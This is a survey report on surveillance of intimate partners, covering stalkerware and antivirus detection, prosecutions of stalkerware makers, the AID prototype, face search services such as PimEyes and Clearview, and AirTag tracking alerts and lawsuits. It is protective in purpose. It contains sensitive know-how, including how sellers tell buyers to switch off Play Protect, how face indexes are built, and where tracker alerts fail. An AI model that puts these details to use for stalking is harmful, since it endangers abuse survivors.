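| Apps matching known signs of stalkerware | 8 | 3 |

Many of the disguised apps had names that sounded like part of the phone's software. Only sideloaded apps recorded typing or offered remote access to the camera. Twelve of them advertised monitoring of dating apps such as Tinder, which doesn't admit anyone under 18, so the sellers probably didn't intend them only for monitoring children.

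The comparison suggests that the store's rules work inside the store, where no app hid itself, but have much less effect on the market as a whole. Four of the sideloaded apps' websites ranked among the 100,000 most popular on the internet, and the paid apps cost between €23 and €60. While choosing their sample, Maier and colleagues also found two products that offered the parent's app on Google Play but the child's app only on the developer's website.

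Google has tightened Android's permissions several times to give users more control over their data, but these changes seem to have done little against stalkerware up to Android 13. Android 11 narrowed apps' access to phone numbers, yet 136 of the 335 stalkerware files built for that version or later could still log calls. Whoever is holding the phone can approve permissions, and during installation that person is the abuser. Jadhav and colleagues found that some files had no spying functions and contained only instructions to guide the abuser through installation.

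They expect the stricter controls on sideloaded apps in Android 14 and later to have a significant effect, but their files are too old to show it. The controls target accessibility services, which read the screen aloud or press buttons for disabled people. All 20 sideloaded apps that Maier and colleagues tested used these services, mainly to see what was on the screen. So did 14 of the 20 apps from Google Play. A complete ban on accessibility services would also hurt the people who depend on them.

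### How well scanners find stalkerware

Security companies' counts of infected phones are hard to compare. Kaspersky reported that stalkerware affected more than 31,000 people worldwide in 2023. In Norton's data for 2017, 107 full surveillance apps appeared on 172,000 phones, about 0.6% of the 27.7 million covered. Each company sees only phones that run its own software and chooses which apps to count. Some phones in Norton's total may have belonged to children or to the abusers themselves.

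Independent tests suggest scanners miss many spy apps. Jadhav and colleagues submitted their files to VirusTotal, a website that checks a file with dozens of antivirus engines. At least one engine flagged nearly every file the site could analyse, but on average only 29% of the roughly 61 engines flagged a given file. The average was 24% for files VirusTotal first received before 2020 and about 30% for newer ones.

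A survivor usually has only one antivirus app, so the 29% figure is closer to her situation than the finding that at least one engine recognises nearly every file. The figure only approximates her chance of detection, because an engine on VirusTotal may behave differently from the same company's phone app. Experts had also already identified the files as stalkerware, and scanners may do worse with a new product.

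Play Protect did better in the test by Maier and colleagues, detecting 13 of the 20 sideloaded apps. It probably does worse against an actual abuser, because 17 of the 20 sellers told customers to turn it off, which someone holding an unlocked phone can do.

Detecting a spy app can also cause trouble. Antivirus software normally warns whoever is using the phone as soon as it finds something, so an abuser who has just installed a spy app may see the warning himself, dismiss it and disable the scanner. Roundy and colleagues considered delaying the alert until the owner had her phone back, but she might then delete the app at once, before anyone had helped her plan for the abuser's reaction. They suggested building safety planning into the warning, though they didn't design or test such a warning. Norton nevertheless began warning customers about the apps that CreepRank had found.

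### Prosecutions, orders and breaches

American prosecutors have rarely charged the people who make stalkerware. In 2014 they indicted the makers of an app called StealthGenie. According to Maier and colleagues, the indictment seems to have persuaded some sellers to talk less about cheating partners in their advertising and more about children and employees.

The next conviction came in 2026. Bryan Fleming's company in Michigan sold pcTattletale, which recorded a phone's screen so the buyer could watch what its user had been doing. Smalley's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* reports that Fleming made a YouTube video recommending the app to people who doubted a spouse's honesty and promised that the spouse wouldn't be able to see it. Department of Homeland Security investigators had looked into more than 100 stalkerware companies since June 2021. They focused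 on Fleming because he worked inside the United States, according to SC Media's *Spyware maker avoids jail time in landmark case*.

Fleming pleaded guilty in January 2026. In April a judge fined him $5,000 and ordered supervised release, with no prison time beyond the day he had already served. heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court* reports that the offence involved sales from 2017 to 2022. At the prices Maier and colleagues paid for similar apps, at most about 200 sales would have covered the fine. The conviction establishes that a maker can be guilty of a crime for selling such a product, but it probably won't deter a company based abroad.

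The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can act without a criminal trial. In 2021 it banned the company behind the SpyFone app and the company's chief executive from the surveillance business, and ordered them to delete the data they had secretly collected. Such an order can shut down a business much more thoroughly than Fleming's fine would have, but the agency must first find a company within its reach.

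The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to make cyberstalking a crime by June 2027. The offence covers repeatedly or continuously tracking or monitoring someone through technology without their consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. A prosecutor could use it against a man who spies on his wife through an app, even if the app's maker can't be prosecuted. The directive doesn't ban the app, and the survivor would still need evidence of who installed it.

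Poor security hurt pcTattletale more than the court case did. The company went out of business after a data breach, according to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*. The security firm Malwarebytes had already reported in 2021 that pcTattletale was careless with the screenshots it secretly took from victims' phones, according to the firm's *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* (2026).

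Other sellers have also had breaches. Maier and colleagues list one in May 2024 that exposed almost 2.4 million email addresses held by mSpy, and another that revealed 130,000 accounts at two other companies. Three of the 20 sideloaded apps they tested sent sensitive data without encryption. If an abuser has installed one of these apps, strangers may therefore read the survivor's messages too.

### Spy apps and automatic analysis

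An app that records calls and takes regular screenshots soon produces more material than anyone would want to go through. Automatic summaries, transcripts and image searches would save an abuser a lot of time, so sellers have a reason to advertise them. But an advertised feature may not work, or may only search for a list of words.

The large audits don't establish how the apps analyse the data they collect. Jadhav and colleagues classified apps only by what they collect, and their files predate the AI assistants that can interpret pictures. About a quarter of the files used an Android microphone setting with "voice recognition" in its name. The setting prepares sound for speech software but doesn't transcribe it, so its use shows only that an app may have been trying to capture clear speech.

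Maier and colleagues tested more recent apps between May and November 2024. The closest feature to AI analysis they recorded was keyword detection, which sends a parent a report when certain terms appear in a child's conversations. A simple word search can do that. To verify a seller's claim about AI, a tester would have to put known messages and pictures on a phone and check what the buyer's dashboard shows about them, including any false reports of threats or affairs. The copied data is also stored on the seller's servers, so a seller could add AI analysis there without changing the app on the survivor's phone, and examining the phone alone would not reveal it.

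### A phone that notices someone else is using it

Most of the abuse that the New York clinic heard about involved ordinary use of a phone or account, which a search for bad apps won't find. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AID, a prototype that instead uses a perception model for defence, to infer from a phone's sensors who is holding it and what they are doing.

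AID has two parts. The first checks whether the owner is using the phone, based on the phone's movements and signals such as battery and memory use, which vary with how people handle a phone. A neural network turns a short stretch of this data into an embedding, as in face recognition, and a classifier decides whether the embedding resembles the owner's. Training the classifier takes about five minutes of the owner's normal use. The second part uses the open app and the person's interactions with the screen to sort activity into nine groups. Eight are sensitive, such as viewing private content or changing account settings, and one is for harmless use.

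The phone records a possible incident only when both conditions hold:

incident = (user is not the owner) and (action is sensitive)

A friend who borrows the phone to watch a video shouldn't trigger it, and neither should the owner when she changes her own password.

The researchers tested AID with 27 participants, who performed set tasks in six everyday apps. It reached an F1 score of 0.928. F1 combines the share of real incidents a system catches with the share of its reports that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. AID was very good at recognising the user, with an F1 of 0.987, but its first guess at which of the nine groups an action belonged to was right only about 60% of the time. A survivor could therefore trust a record that someone else had used her phone more than a record of what that person did, such as reading her messages.

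AID wrongly flagged 7% of harmless activity. If that rate applied to whole sessions, a phone with 200 harmless sessions a week would produce 14 false reports, possibly far more than the times an abuser picked up the phone. The rate fell to 1.6% when AID could list the three most likely actions, but that is an easier test and leaves more for a person to sort out.

The participants were healthy pairs who knew each other well, and none were survivors. Yang and colleagues chose them for ethical reasons and present the work as a test of whether the signals exist, and it shows that they do. An abuser who stands over his partner and makes her open her messages would be harder to catch, because she would be the one holding the phone. One of the five experts the researchers interviewed also warned that an abuser and a survivor may use the same device, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

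AID also resembles stalkerware in that it hides behind a disguised screen, runs in the background and uses Android's accessibility functions to track what someone does. An abuser who found it might react as violently as he would to the removal of his own spy app, and one who installed it on his partner's phone could misuse its records. Yang and colleagues reduced these risks by analysing the data on the phone itself and leaving out live alerts and automatic blocking. The reports would go to a security clinic, where a consultant would have to work out with the survivor what each one meant.

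## 2020 to 2026: Face search becomes available to anyone

An abuser who has lost access to a survivor's phone and accounts usually still has photographs of her. A face search engine takes a photo and returns other pictures of that person from the web, with links to the pages they came from. It can match an old wedding photo to a picture that somebody else took of her last month, whereas an ordinary reverse image search mostly finds copies of the same picture.

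Until about 2020, people could reasonably expect only the police and other government agencies to have face search tools. POGO's *Face recognition in the hands of stalkers, harassers and vigilantes* explains that face recognition needed a large collection of good, named photographs, such as mugshots or driving-licence photos, which governments held. Google could have built a face search for the public but held the technology back, according to Michigan Public (2023).

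In January 2020 the New York Times revealed that Clearview AI, a small American company, had avoided the need for a government database by copying pictures from the web. Clearview claimed to have more than three billion images from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other sites (extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Use of Clearview AI's facial recognition app by law enforcement raises surveillance*). The company said it sold only to law enforcement, but a data breach soon showed that its customer list included many businesses (Wikipedia, *Clearview AI*). Kashmir Hill, the reporter who exposed Clearview, later stressed that it had made no technological breakthrough (*A secretive startup’s quest to end privacy through facial recognition*). Al Gidari, a privacy professor, predicted many more such companies because "there is no monopoly on math" (quoted in Stanford CIS,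 *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*).

Two programmers in Poland founded PimEyes, a face search engine open to anyone, in 2017. An early press report in the AI Incident Database put its collection at more than 900 million images. By October 2023 the company claimed nearly three billion faces and about 118,000 searches a day, according to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children's faces* (2023). *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Köver, 2026) reports that a subscription in Germany costs €32.90 a month and covers up to 75 faces a day.

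### From a crawled page to a list of links

A face search engine does most of its work before any customer arrives:

1. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, collects pictures from public websites.
2. A detector finds the faces in each picture and crops them.
3. A neural network turns each face into an embedding, the list of numbers that comes out similar for two pictures of the same person.
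4. The service stores the embeddings in an index, along with the address of the page each picture came from. The index keeps similar embeddings together so that a search can skip most of them.
5. When a customer uploads a photo, the same network computes its embedding, and the software compares it with the likeliest part of the index.
6. The service ranks the closest faces and returns them with their links.

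An index of a billion faces can fit on an external hard drive. If each face's embedding has 512 numbers of four bytes each, the index takes up about two terabytes (512 × 4 × 1,000,000,000 bytes). Collecting the pictures takes more work, but websites have already published them.

The customer gets the person's name from the linked page, which might be a staff directory, a local newspaper or a running club's race results, so the engine doesn't need to have it.

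### A thousand lookalikes

NIST, the American standards institute that tests face recognition software, calls the collection of stored faces the gallery. If the gallery holds *N* faces and the software matches two different people at a rate of *f* per comparison, a search should return about *N* × *f* wrong faces. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, if the comparisons are independent. The illustrative figures below assume one false match per million comparisons. This rate is realistic, since NIST uses it by default in its one-to-one comparison tests, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

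| Faces in the gallery | Expected wrong matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00005 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 12 million | 12 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically certain |

The same software therefore almost never makes a false match when it checks a visitor against 50 friends and relatives, but returns about 1,000 wrong candidates when it searches a billion faces. The real number could be lower, because NIST recommends measuring false matches on pairs of people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, who are harder to tell apart than two people picked at random from the web. It could also be higher, because many web pictures are blurred or badly lit.

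An abuser searching for his former wife can discard the lookalikes because he knows her face, but he can't do this when he is trying to identify an unfamiliar man standing beside her in a photo. If the search engine's database has no pictures of that man, every result is wrong, although the closest match may still look convincing.

The search lists results in order of similarity, so the former wife's own pictures will usually be near the top. It can miss most of them and still succeed, because one picture that shows her new employer's name may be enough. In its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), NIST measures how high the right face ranks for police investigations, where people review the closest candidates, but requires a strict threshold for boarding an aircraft, where nobody checks each match. An abuser looking for his former wife reviews the candidates himself,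 as the police do.

Face search matters most to a survivor who has moved or changed her name. A new name keeps her out of an ordinary web search for the old one, but a face search can still find her photographs. Aging doesn't protect her much either, since NIST's tests include photographs taken more than ten years apart. Even if she avoids posting pictures of herself, a colleague, a school or a wedding photographer may post one. The search returns links rather than a home address, and it can't find pictures that the crawler never reached, such as those in a private account. A survivor with no recent public photographs is fairly safe from it, though it may be hard for her to be sure that none exist.

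### What NIST's tests show

The leading systems are very accurate on good photographs. In February 2023 the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in NIST's mugshot test with a gallery of 12 million, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in the mugshot tests, again with 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors in matching visa photos to border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but didn't give the error rate. The gaps between leading companies are also narrowing (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*), so a service doesn't need the very best supplier.

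These figures probably overstate the accuracy of a web search. Visa and police photos are taken with the person facing a decent camera, while a crawler collects whatever people post. NIST's largest mugshot gallery is also less than a hundredth the size PimEyes claimed for its database in 2023. PimEyes advertises "99.5% Search Accuracy" on its site, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, but a single figure can't separate false matches from missed ones. It can't mean that 99.5% of individual comparisons are right, because a search of a billion faces would then produce about five million errors.

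Accuracy also varies between groups of people. With one algorithm that NIST highlights, searches for East Asian women who weren't in the gallery produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. The gallery contained more than three times as many East Asian women, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Another algorithm kept the difference within a factor of three, so developers can do much better. The problem persisted in September 2026, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026). A jealous man who tries to identify somebody in his partner's photos is therefore more likely to accuse the wrong person if the software produces more false matches for that person's group.

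He may also trust the score too much. PimEyes charges extra for details such as the probability that two pictures show the same person, according to *No action taken against PimEyes*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb. NIST warns that similarity scores can't be read as probabilities. A company could convert scores into probabilities, but the result would depend on whose photos it used to work out the conversion.

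### Searching dating apps for a partner

Some companies market face search to suspicious partners. Tinder doesn't normally let users look up a particular person, because it chooses which profiles to show partly by the user's location. 404 Media's *Viral cheater buster sites use facial recognition* describes reporters' tests of several sites that get around this limit. A customer uploads a photo of someone's face, and the site finds that person's Tinder profile. The sites also revealed the person's approximate location at particular times and tracked changes to the profile, including new photos.

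The matching was accurate in the tests, according to The Hustle's *Catch-a-cheater apps vs. anti-facial recognition tech*. This is partly because some services narrow the search before comparing faces, which leaves fewer chances for a false match. OopsBusted, which appeared by February 2024 and covered Tinder, Hinge and Bumble, asked for a name and location and let customers set an age range, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition service says it is for suspicious lovers, not stalking*. If that left 20,000 profiles, a rate of one false match per million comparisons would produce a wrong face in only about one search in 50.

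Finding the right profile still doesn't prove an affair. The Hustle points out that the apps don't show why a profile exists, and someone may have forgotten to delete an old one. An abuser may not accept that explanation. For a survivor who has left, the rough location is more dangerous because it could reveal to the abuser which city she now lives in.

These sites are marketed much like stalkerware, but they are easier to use against someone who has moved out because the buyer doesn't need physical access to her phone. TikTok videos have promoted the sites, and some of the videos were staged to show people catching a partner on Tinder, according to Marketplace's *Sites marketed as tools for catching infidelity can also be misused* (2025).

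Tinder has introduced face recognition of its own, requiring new users in California to take a short video selfie, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition turns dating apps into a new surveillance front*. This makes it harder to open an account with someone else's pictures, which should reduce impersonation. Outside sites can still copy a real user's profile, and the selfie requirement makes it more likely that the face on that profile is the user's own.

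### Confirmed cases and warnings

The best-documented misuse of face search is against strangers. In Russia in 2016, FindFace let anyone search the social network VKontakte by face, and users identified and harassed women who had appeared in pornography. Michigan Public reported that people on TikTok used PimEyes in 2023 to identify strangers, including a cameraman at a Taylor Swift concert. TikTok bans posts with personal information that could lead to stalking, but the video identifying the cameraman was still up when the story ran. A press report in the AI Incident Database mentions users "stalking women around the Web".

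None of these reports describes an abuser using face search to find a former partner. Reporters produced the dating-app findings by testing the sites, which shows that the tools work but not who buys them. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, has warned that such technology enables coercive control. In 2022 the British campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to the data regulator that PimEyes facilitates stalking, according to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes accused of “surveillance and stalking”* (2022). Both warnings are credible, but neither measures how often such abuse happens.

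The lack of confirmed partner cases is weak evidence that they are rare, because these searches leave no trace on a survivor's phone. The company would have the best records. If one in 10,000 of the 118,000 daily searches targeted a former partner in hiding, there would be about 12 such searches a day. That rate is invented, but it shows that a serious problem could easily go unnoticed among ordinary searches.

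### The companies' defence and their safeguards

Face search also has legitimate uses, including for survivors. PimEyes presents itself as a way for people to find where their own pictures appear. A woman whose abuser has posted intimate images of her could use it to find them and ask the websites to take them down. A rival, FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search*, emphasises checking other people and promises to expose romance scammers, sex offenders and abusers. Someone starting to date again after an abusive marriage might well want to check a new partner this way. An ordinary reverse image search can often catch a scammer who has copied someone else's photos, but face search may also find different pictures of the person in them.

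In a 2022 interview that Köver's article links to, PimEyes' chief executive defended the service under the headline "The human is the stalker, not the search engine" (in translation). That is true but incomplete, because the company decides which searches to allow. Its terms said in 2022 that the service was for people looking up information about themselves, but Köver describes the actual procedure as uploading a photo and ticking a few boxes. A limit of 75 faces a day also seems too high for a service meant for finding oneself, even allowing for photographers and people who manage images for others.

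PimEyes could add a stronger check by asking for a live selfie and comparing it with the uploaded picture. This one-to-one comparison is far easier than searching a billion faces. It would let a survivor search for her own images while blocking many searches for other people. It would also prevent users from checking a suspected scammer, and the company would lose any customers who came to look up someone else.

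In October 2023, PimEyes's chief executive, Giorgi Gobronidze, told the New York Times that the company had taken technical measures to block searches of children's faces, under what it called a "no harm policy". This could be quite valuable to a survivor with children, because an abuser has pictures of them too, and a photo on a school's website could lead him to the whole family. However, the software has to judge age from a face, so it will probably make mistakes with teenagers, and the policy doesn't block searches for the children's mother.

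A survivor can ask to opt out of PimEyes and FaceCheck.ID, which both have pages for such requests. But an opt-out suffers from the same errors as a search, because the service has to recognise her in a picture to hide it. Matching that is too strict leaves some of her pictures visible, while matching that is too loose hides other people's. The photos also remain on the websites where the crawler found them. A request to one company has no effect on its rivals, so she has to know which services exist and keep checking for new ones.

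Opting out by face also means giving a photo to a company she has little reason to trust. People-finding companies don't always protect the data they hold. In August 2026 a researcher found an exposed ClarityCheck database with nine million images, according to *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (Arntz, 2026). Opting out is probably still worthwhile for someone in hiding, but it is unfair to make her responsible for removing herself from a collection she never agreed to join.

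### Laws against collecting faces

The United States has no federal law on face recognition, but Illinois, Texas and Washington have laws on biometric data, as GZERO Media's *Your face is all over the internet* explains. The Illinois law, passed in 2008, is the most useful to individuals. It requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and people can sue a company for $1,000 if it breaks the law negligently or $5,000 if it does so deliberately or recklessly.

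The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under this law in 2020, on behalf of clients that included groups helping survivors of domestic and sexual violence. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals nationwide access to its database. This is a substantial success against partner surveillance because it keeps a very large face database away from ordinary buyers. The settlement left police use outside Illinois mostly intact. The suit worked against a company with offices, customers and money in the United States.

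European data-protection law is stricter on paper, since it generally forbids using biometric data to identify people unless they explicitly consent or a narrow exception applies. Matthias Marx, a member of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, asked Clearview for his data two days after the New York Times story and then complained to the Hamburg regulator, according to Reclaim Your Face's *How he reclaimed his face from ClearviewAI*. The regulator found the company's profiles of Europeans illegal. But Biometric Update's *Delete one person’s biometric records, German Data Protection Authority orders Clearview AI* reports that after 11 months it ordered Clearview to delete only the numbers computed from Marx's face.

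Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, but its collection has kept growing, from three billion images in 2020 to the 60 billion faces in the title of Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*. Vlačihová calls the case a test of European enforcement and says the test is going badly.

PimEyes has been even harder to reach. Somebody complained about it to the Hamburg regulator in July 2020. Over the next five years the company claimed to be based in Poland, the Seychelles, Belize and then Dubai. The regulator concluded that PimEyes was probably breaking the law but sent it only an "information letter", arguing that the company was in Dubai and didn't answer enquiries. On 30 April 2026 noyb sued to make the regulator act, with support from the Chaos Computer Club (kantorkel (2026), in *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance*). According to noyb, the regulator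 apparently never checked whether the company's addresses were real.

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping (bulk copying) of pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. This ban seems to fit PimEyes closely. It applies to the company building the database and doesn't make an abuser's search an offence, but enforcing it would leave abusers with fewer pictures to search.

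Germany didn't name the Bundesnetzagentur, its federal network regulator, to enforce the ban until the summer of 2026. By October the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes and wouldn't say whether it was investigating, according to Köver. It can investigate without a complaint. In April 2026 the German government proposed letting federal police compare suspects' faces with public pictures online, and civil-society groups fear that the police could end up hiring Clearview or PimEyes, as Biometric Update's *German gov’t retries pitch to let police use facial recognition* reports.

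Enforcement is harder after a company moves abroad, but still possible. noyb suggests freezing PimEyes' money in Europe, ordering its service providers to delete the data, or taking measures against its Georgian managing director personally. The first two look more promising than another letter, because a bank or hosting company in Europe would have to comply even if PimEyes never replied.

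## 2021 to 2026: Bluetooth trackers and the alerts that reveal them

A face search may lead an abuser to the name of a survivor's new employer, while a tracker hidden in her car can show him where she is now. He needs only a moment beside the car, or with their child's schoolbag, to plant one. The cheapest trackers are small Bluetooth tags that people attach to keys and luggage. A hidden tag has to keep transmitting for the abuser to find it, so the survivor's phone can often detect it too. The phone may then show an unwanted-tracking alert, which warns her that a tracker registered to someone else is moving with her.

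### How strangers' phones locate a tag

A Bluetooth tag such as Apple's AirTag has no satellite receiver. It sends out short radio messages, and passing phones report where they were when they picked one up. Heinrich, Bittner and Hollick (2022), in *AirGuard*, describe how this works on Apple's network, Find My:

1. During set-up, the tag and its owner's phone agree on a secret that lets both compute the same series of encryption keys.
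2. When the tag has been away from the owner's phone for a while, it broadcasts its current public key. Anyone can use this key to encrypt a message, but only the owner can decrypt it.
3. A stranger's iPhone picks up the key, encrypts its own location with it and uploads the result to Apple.
4. The owner's phone downloads the report and decrypts it.

The system protects the owner's privacy well, since even Apple shouldn't be able to read the location. In cities the reports are accurate to about 30 metres. *A Tale of Three Location Trackers* (2025) cites earlier tests in which tags in populated areas relayed their location within an hour 98% of the time. Reports that frequent can reveal where somebody lives and works.

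If a tag always broadcast the same identifier, anyone with a Bluetooth receiver could recognise its owner whenever she walked past. Tags therefore change their identifiers, but this also makes a planted tag harder to notice. A survivor's phone can detect that a tag is following her only if it keeps receiving the same identifier. If the identifier changed every 15 minutes, a single tag would look like four different tags in an hour, each present for only 15 minutes.

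*Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of Apple and Google's joint specification, sets out the compromise the companies settled on. A tag near its owner changes its identifier every 15 minutes, but a tag separated from its owner keeps the same one for 24 hours. The longer interval lets other people's phones recognise a planted tag, but it also somewhat reduces the privacy of someone who has lost a tagged bag.

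A better design might avoid most of this trade-off. *DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026) describes a proposal by Eldridge and colleagues based on secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces that are useless until someone has collected enough of them. Only a phone that stayed near a tag would collect enough pieces to recognise it. The tag could then change its visible identifier every 60 seconds. Researchers still need to find out how well this works in places with many tags.

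### AirTag's launch in 2021

Apple released AirTag in April 2021 for $29. Other companies already sold trackers, but those mostly relied on phones with the maker's app installed to locate them, while AirTag could use the iPhones people already carried. From the start, iPhones could warn their users about an unknown AirTag. The tag also made a sound when moved, but only after three days away from its owner, which gave an abuser enough time to learn the address of a shelter.

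Apple offered Android users no protection until December 2021, when it released an app called Tracker Detect. The app searched for tags only when the user started a scan, so it was little help to anyone who didn't already suspect a tracker.

Reports of stalking began almost immediately. A December 2022 complaint against Apple, described in WTHR's *Apple Lawsuit* (2022), alleged that people had found AirTags in their purses, on their cars and sewn into their clothes, and that at least two murderers had used AirTags to track their victims.

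In AirTag's first three years, Apple reportedly received more than 40,000 reports of stalking, or about 37 a day, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026). The total doesn't show how many reports Apple confirmed or how many involved partners, but it is too large to dismiss as a few unusual cases. Internal documents from the litigation show that Apple expected its safeguards to "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use". Apple also admitted that it should have consulted domestic abuse organisations about its unwanted-tracking policy before the launch.

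### From a radio signal to a warning

A phone can't detect why a tag is nearby, so it must infer unwanted tracking from signals and movement. It first ignores its user's own tags and any tag still near its owner, such as one on a visitor's keys, which would otherwise trigger alerts throughout the visit. Under the joint specification, a tag must mark itself as separated once it has been away from its owner's phone for more than about 30 minutes.

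The phone then records when and where it hears each separated tag. In its simplest form, the test for travelling together is:

suspicious = (heard for at least time *T*) and (moved at least distance *D*)

Heinrich and colleagues worked out Apple's default values by studying the December 2021 iPhone software. They also wrote AirGuard, a free Android app with its own rule.

| | iPhone software, December 2021 | AirGuard, 2022 |
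|---|---|---|
| Minimum time | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Minimum distance | 840 metres | 400 metres |
| Scans | Every 1 to 5 minutes | Every 15 minutes at most, with at least three sightings |
| When it warns | Often hours later, or when the user gets home | At once |

The iPhone also compared the places its user visited, and a tag present at two successive stops counted as suspicious.

After an alert, the survivor can see a map of where the tag has been with her and make the tag play a sound. The specification requires the sound to last 5 to 30 seconds. Once she has found the tag, she can look up its identifier and part of the owner's contact details, such as the last four digits of a phone number, which may be enough for her to recognise a former husband's. She can also disable the tag, for example by taking out the battery.

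Disabling a tracker immediately can alert the abuser or damage evidence, as removing spyware can, and Delano and colleagues want alerts to explain these risks. Network operators should keep a record of each tracker's owner for at least 25 days after the owner removes it from their account, so police who ask in time may still be able to identify the owner.

A tag with a motion sensor can alert people who don't have a phone that can detect it. The tag starts making sounds when moved after 8 to 24 hours away from its owner, a large improvement on the earlier three-day delay.

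### False alarms and late warnings

Suppose two women set off at noon, each with a separated tag in the car. One has borrowed her sister's car, and the sister's tag is on the spare keys. The other is a survivor driving home after handing over the children, and her former husband has hidden a tag in her car.

| Time | Borrowed car | Survivor's car |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | She sets off | She sets off |
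| 12:10 | A 10-minute threshold produces a false alarm | A 10-minute threshold warns her while she can still drive somewhere else |
| 12:40 | She returns the car | She arrives home |
| 14:00 | A two-hour threshold has produced no alarm | A two-hour threshold warns her 80 minutes after the tag has revealed her address |

A short threshold is better for the survivor, but a family that shares a car could get an alert on every trip. People who get many false alarms may start to ignore them. Changing the threshold can't solve this, because an abuser's tag and a family member's tag behave identically for the first 40 minutes.

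Delano and colleagues suggest letting people choose how sensitive their alerts are and temporarily mute tags they trust. They also propose a confidence score that rises when the same tag reappears in different places over a longer period. Both ideas seem sensible, although a score that needs several days of evidence would come too late for the survivor in the table.

Alerts work worst for victims who live with their abuser. The abuser's phone is close to the tag for much of the day, so the tag often counts as being with its owner. In one of Delano and colleagues' composite cases, based on reports from the field, a survivor's partner keeps learning which friends she visits. She eventually gets an alert and suspects the tag is in her car, but she can't find it. Her partner controls the family's money, so she can't take the car to a mechanic without his finding out.

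### How long alerts take

Heinrich and colleagues tested AirGuard against an iPhone in three situations, using the same AirTag for both:

| Where the AirTag was | iPhone | AirGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Coat pocket | 1 hour 45 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Backpack | 4 hours 14 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Car, on two half-hour drives | No alert | 4 hours 18 minutes, during the second drive |

The iPhone was slower even though it scanned more often and needed only 10 minutes of evidence. In the backpack test, it recorded the AirTag at 87 locations before alerting the tester. The delay occurred because Apple chose to hold back the notification, perhaps to reduce false alarms. In the pocket test, the alert arrived as the tester got home, by which time an abuser would have had the address.

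Many of AirGuard's early warnings were probably false alarms. More than 30,000 of its users shared anonymous data, and over six weeks from December 2021 the app sent 2,494 alerts to 1,325 people. AirTags and similar accessories caused only 29% of the alerts. Almost all the rest probably came from ordinary Apple devices such as laptops, which few people would use to track someone. Users marked just 97 alerts as false, but reporting was voluntary.

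The roughly 720 alerts from accessories are more worrying, although some users may have been testing the app with their own tags. People who install such an app are more likely than most to suspect a tracker, so the data can't show how common tracking is in general.

Later tests suggest that the built-in alerts have become faster. In trials for *AirCatch* (2026), alerts for the tags that a phone could detect took at least 30 minutes, which is longer than many drives home, and sometimes more than an hour. AirGuard still warned sooner than either Apple's or Google's system. The 2022 and 2026 tests used different routes and conditions, so they don't measure the improvement exactly.

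### When people get an alert but can't use it

The lawsuits against Apple give some idea of what people do with an alert and show where they get stuck. The allegations come from people whom the safeguards mostly failed, so they can't show how often alerts succeed.

Vince Chhabria, the federal judge in the main case, described two of the plaintiffs' accounts in a March 2024 order (Chhabria (2024), in *Hughes et al v. Apple, Inc*). John Kirkman had tried to keep his new address from his estranged wife, but she turned up at the house one weekend in 2022. A tracking alert appeared on his iPad the next day. His daughter had received one earlier, while riding in his car, but hadn't mentioned it because she didn't know what it meant. Kirkman searched for several days before finding an AirTag taped inside the rear bumper.

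Àine O'Neill understood her alert and heard the tag playing a sound somewhere under her car. She and her roommate couldn't find it, and neither could a repair shop. A second shop said it would have to strip the car, which she couldn't afford. Apple told her that it couldn't disable the tag remotely, and the police said they couldn't fully help until she had it. The alerts went on for more than a month, and she left Los Angeles and moved back to Ireland.

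The alerts have also worked as intended. Marissa Maginnis got one on the day she saw her former husband at a court hearing, then found and disabled an AirTag in her car, according to Courthouse News' *Class thinned in Apple AirTag stalker suit*. A later alert led her to a second tag in her son's pencil bag. Another plaintiff, Pamela Laun, didn't understand her notification and found the tag two months later. Clearer wording might have helped Kirkman's daughter and Laun, but O'Neill needed a louder tag or a way to switch it off remotely. Delano and colleagues want the standards group to consider remote disabling, as long as nobody can use it to sabotage other people's tags.

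### The lawsuits against Apple

In his 2024 order, Chhabria let three of the 38 plaintiffs, each a Californian, pursue claims for negligence and a defective product. He thought it obvious that a small, cheap tracker would attract stalkers, but called the legal question close and said Apple might still win. In November 2024 he dismissed plaintiffs who had no Apple device and lived outside California. The plaintiffs' lawyer said roughly half of the proposed class had Android phones.

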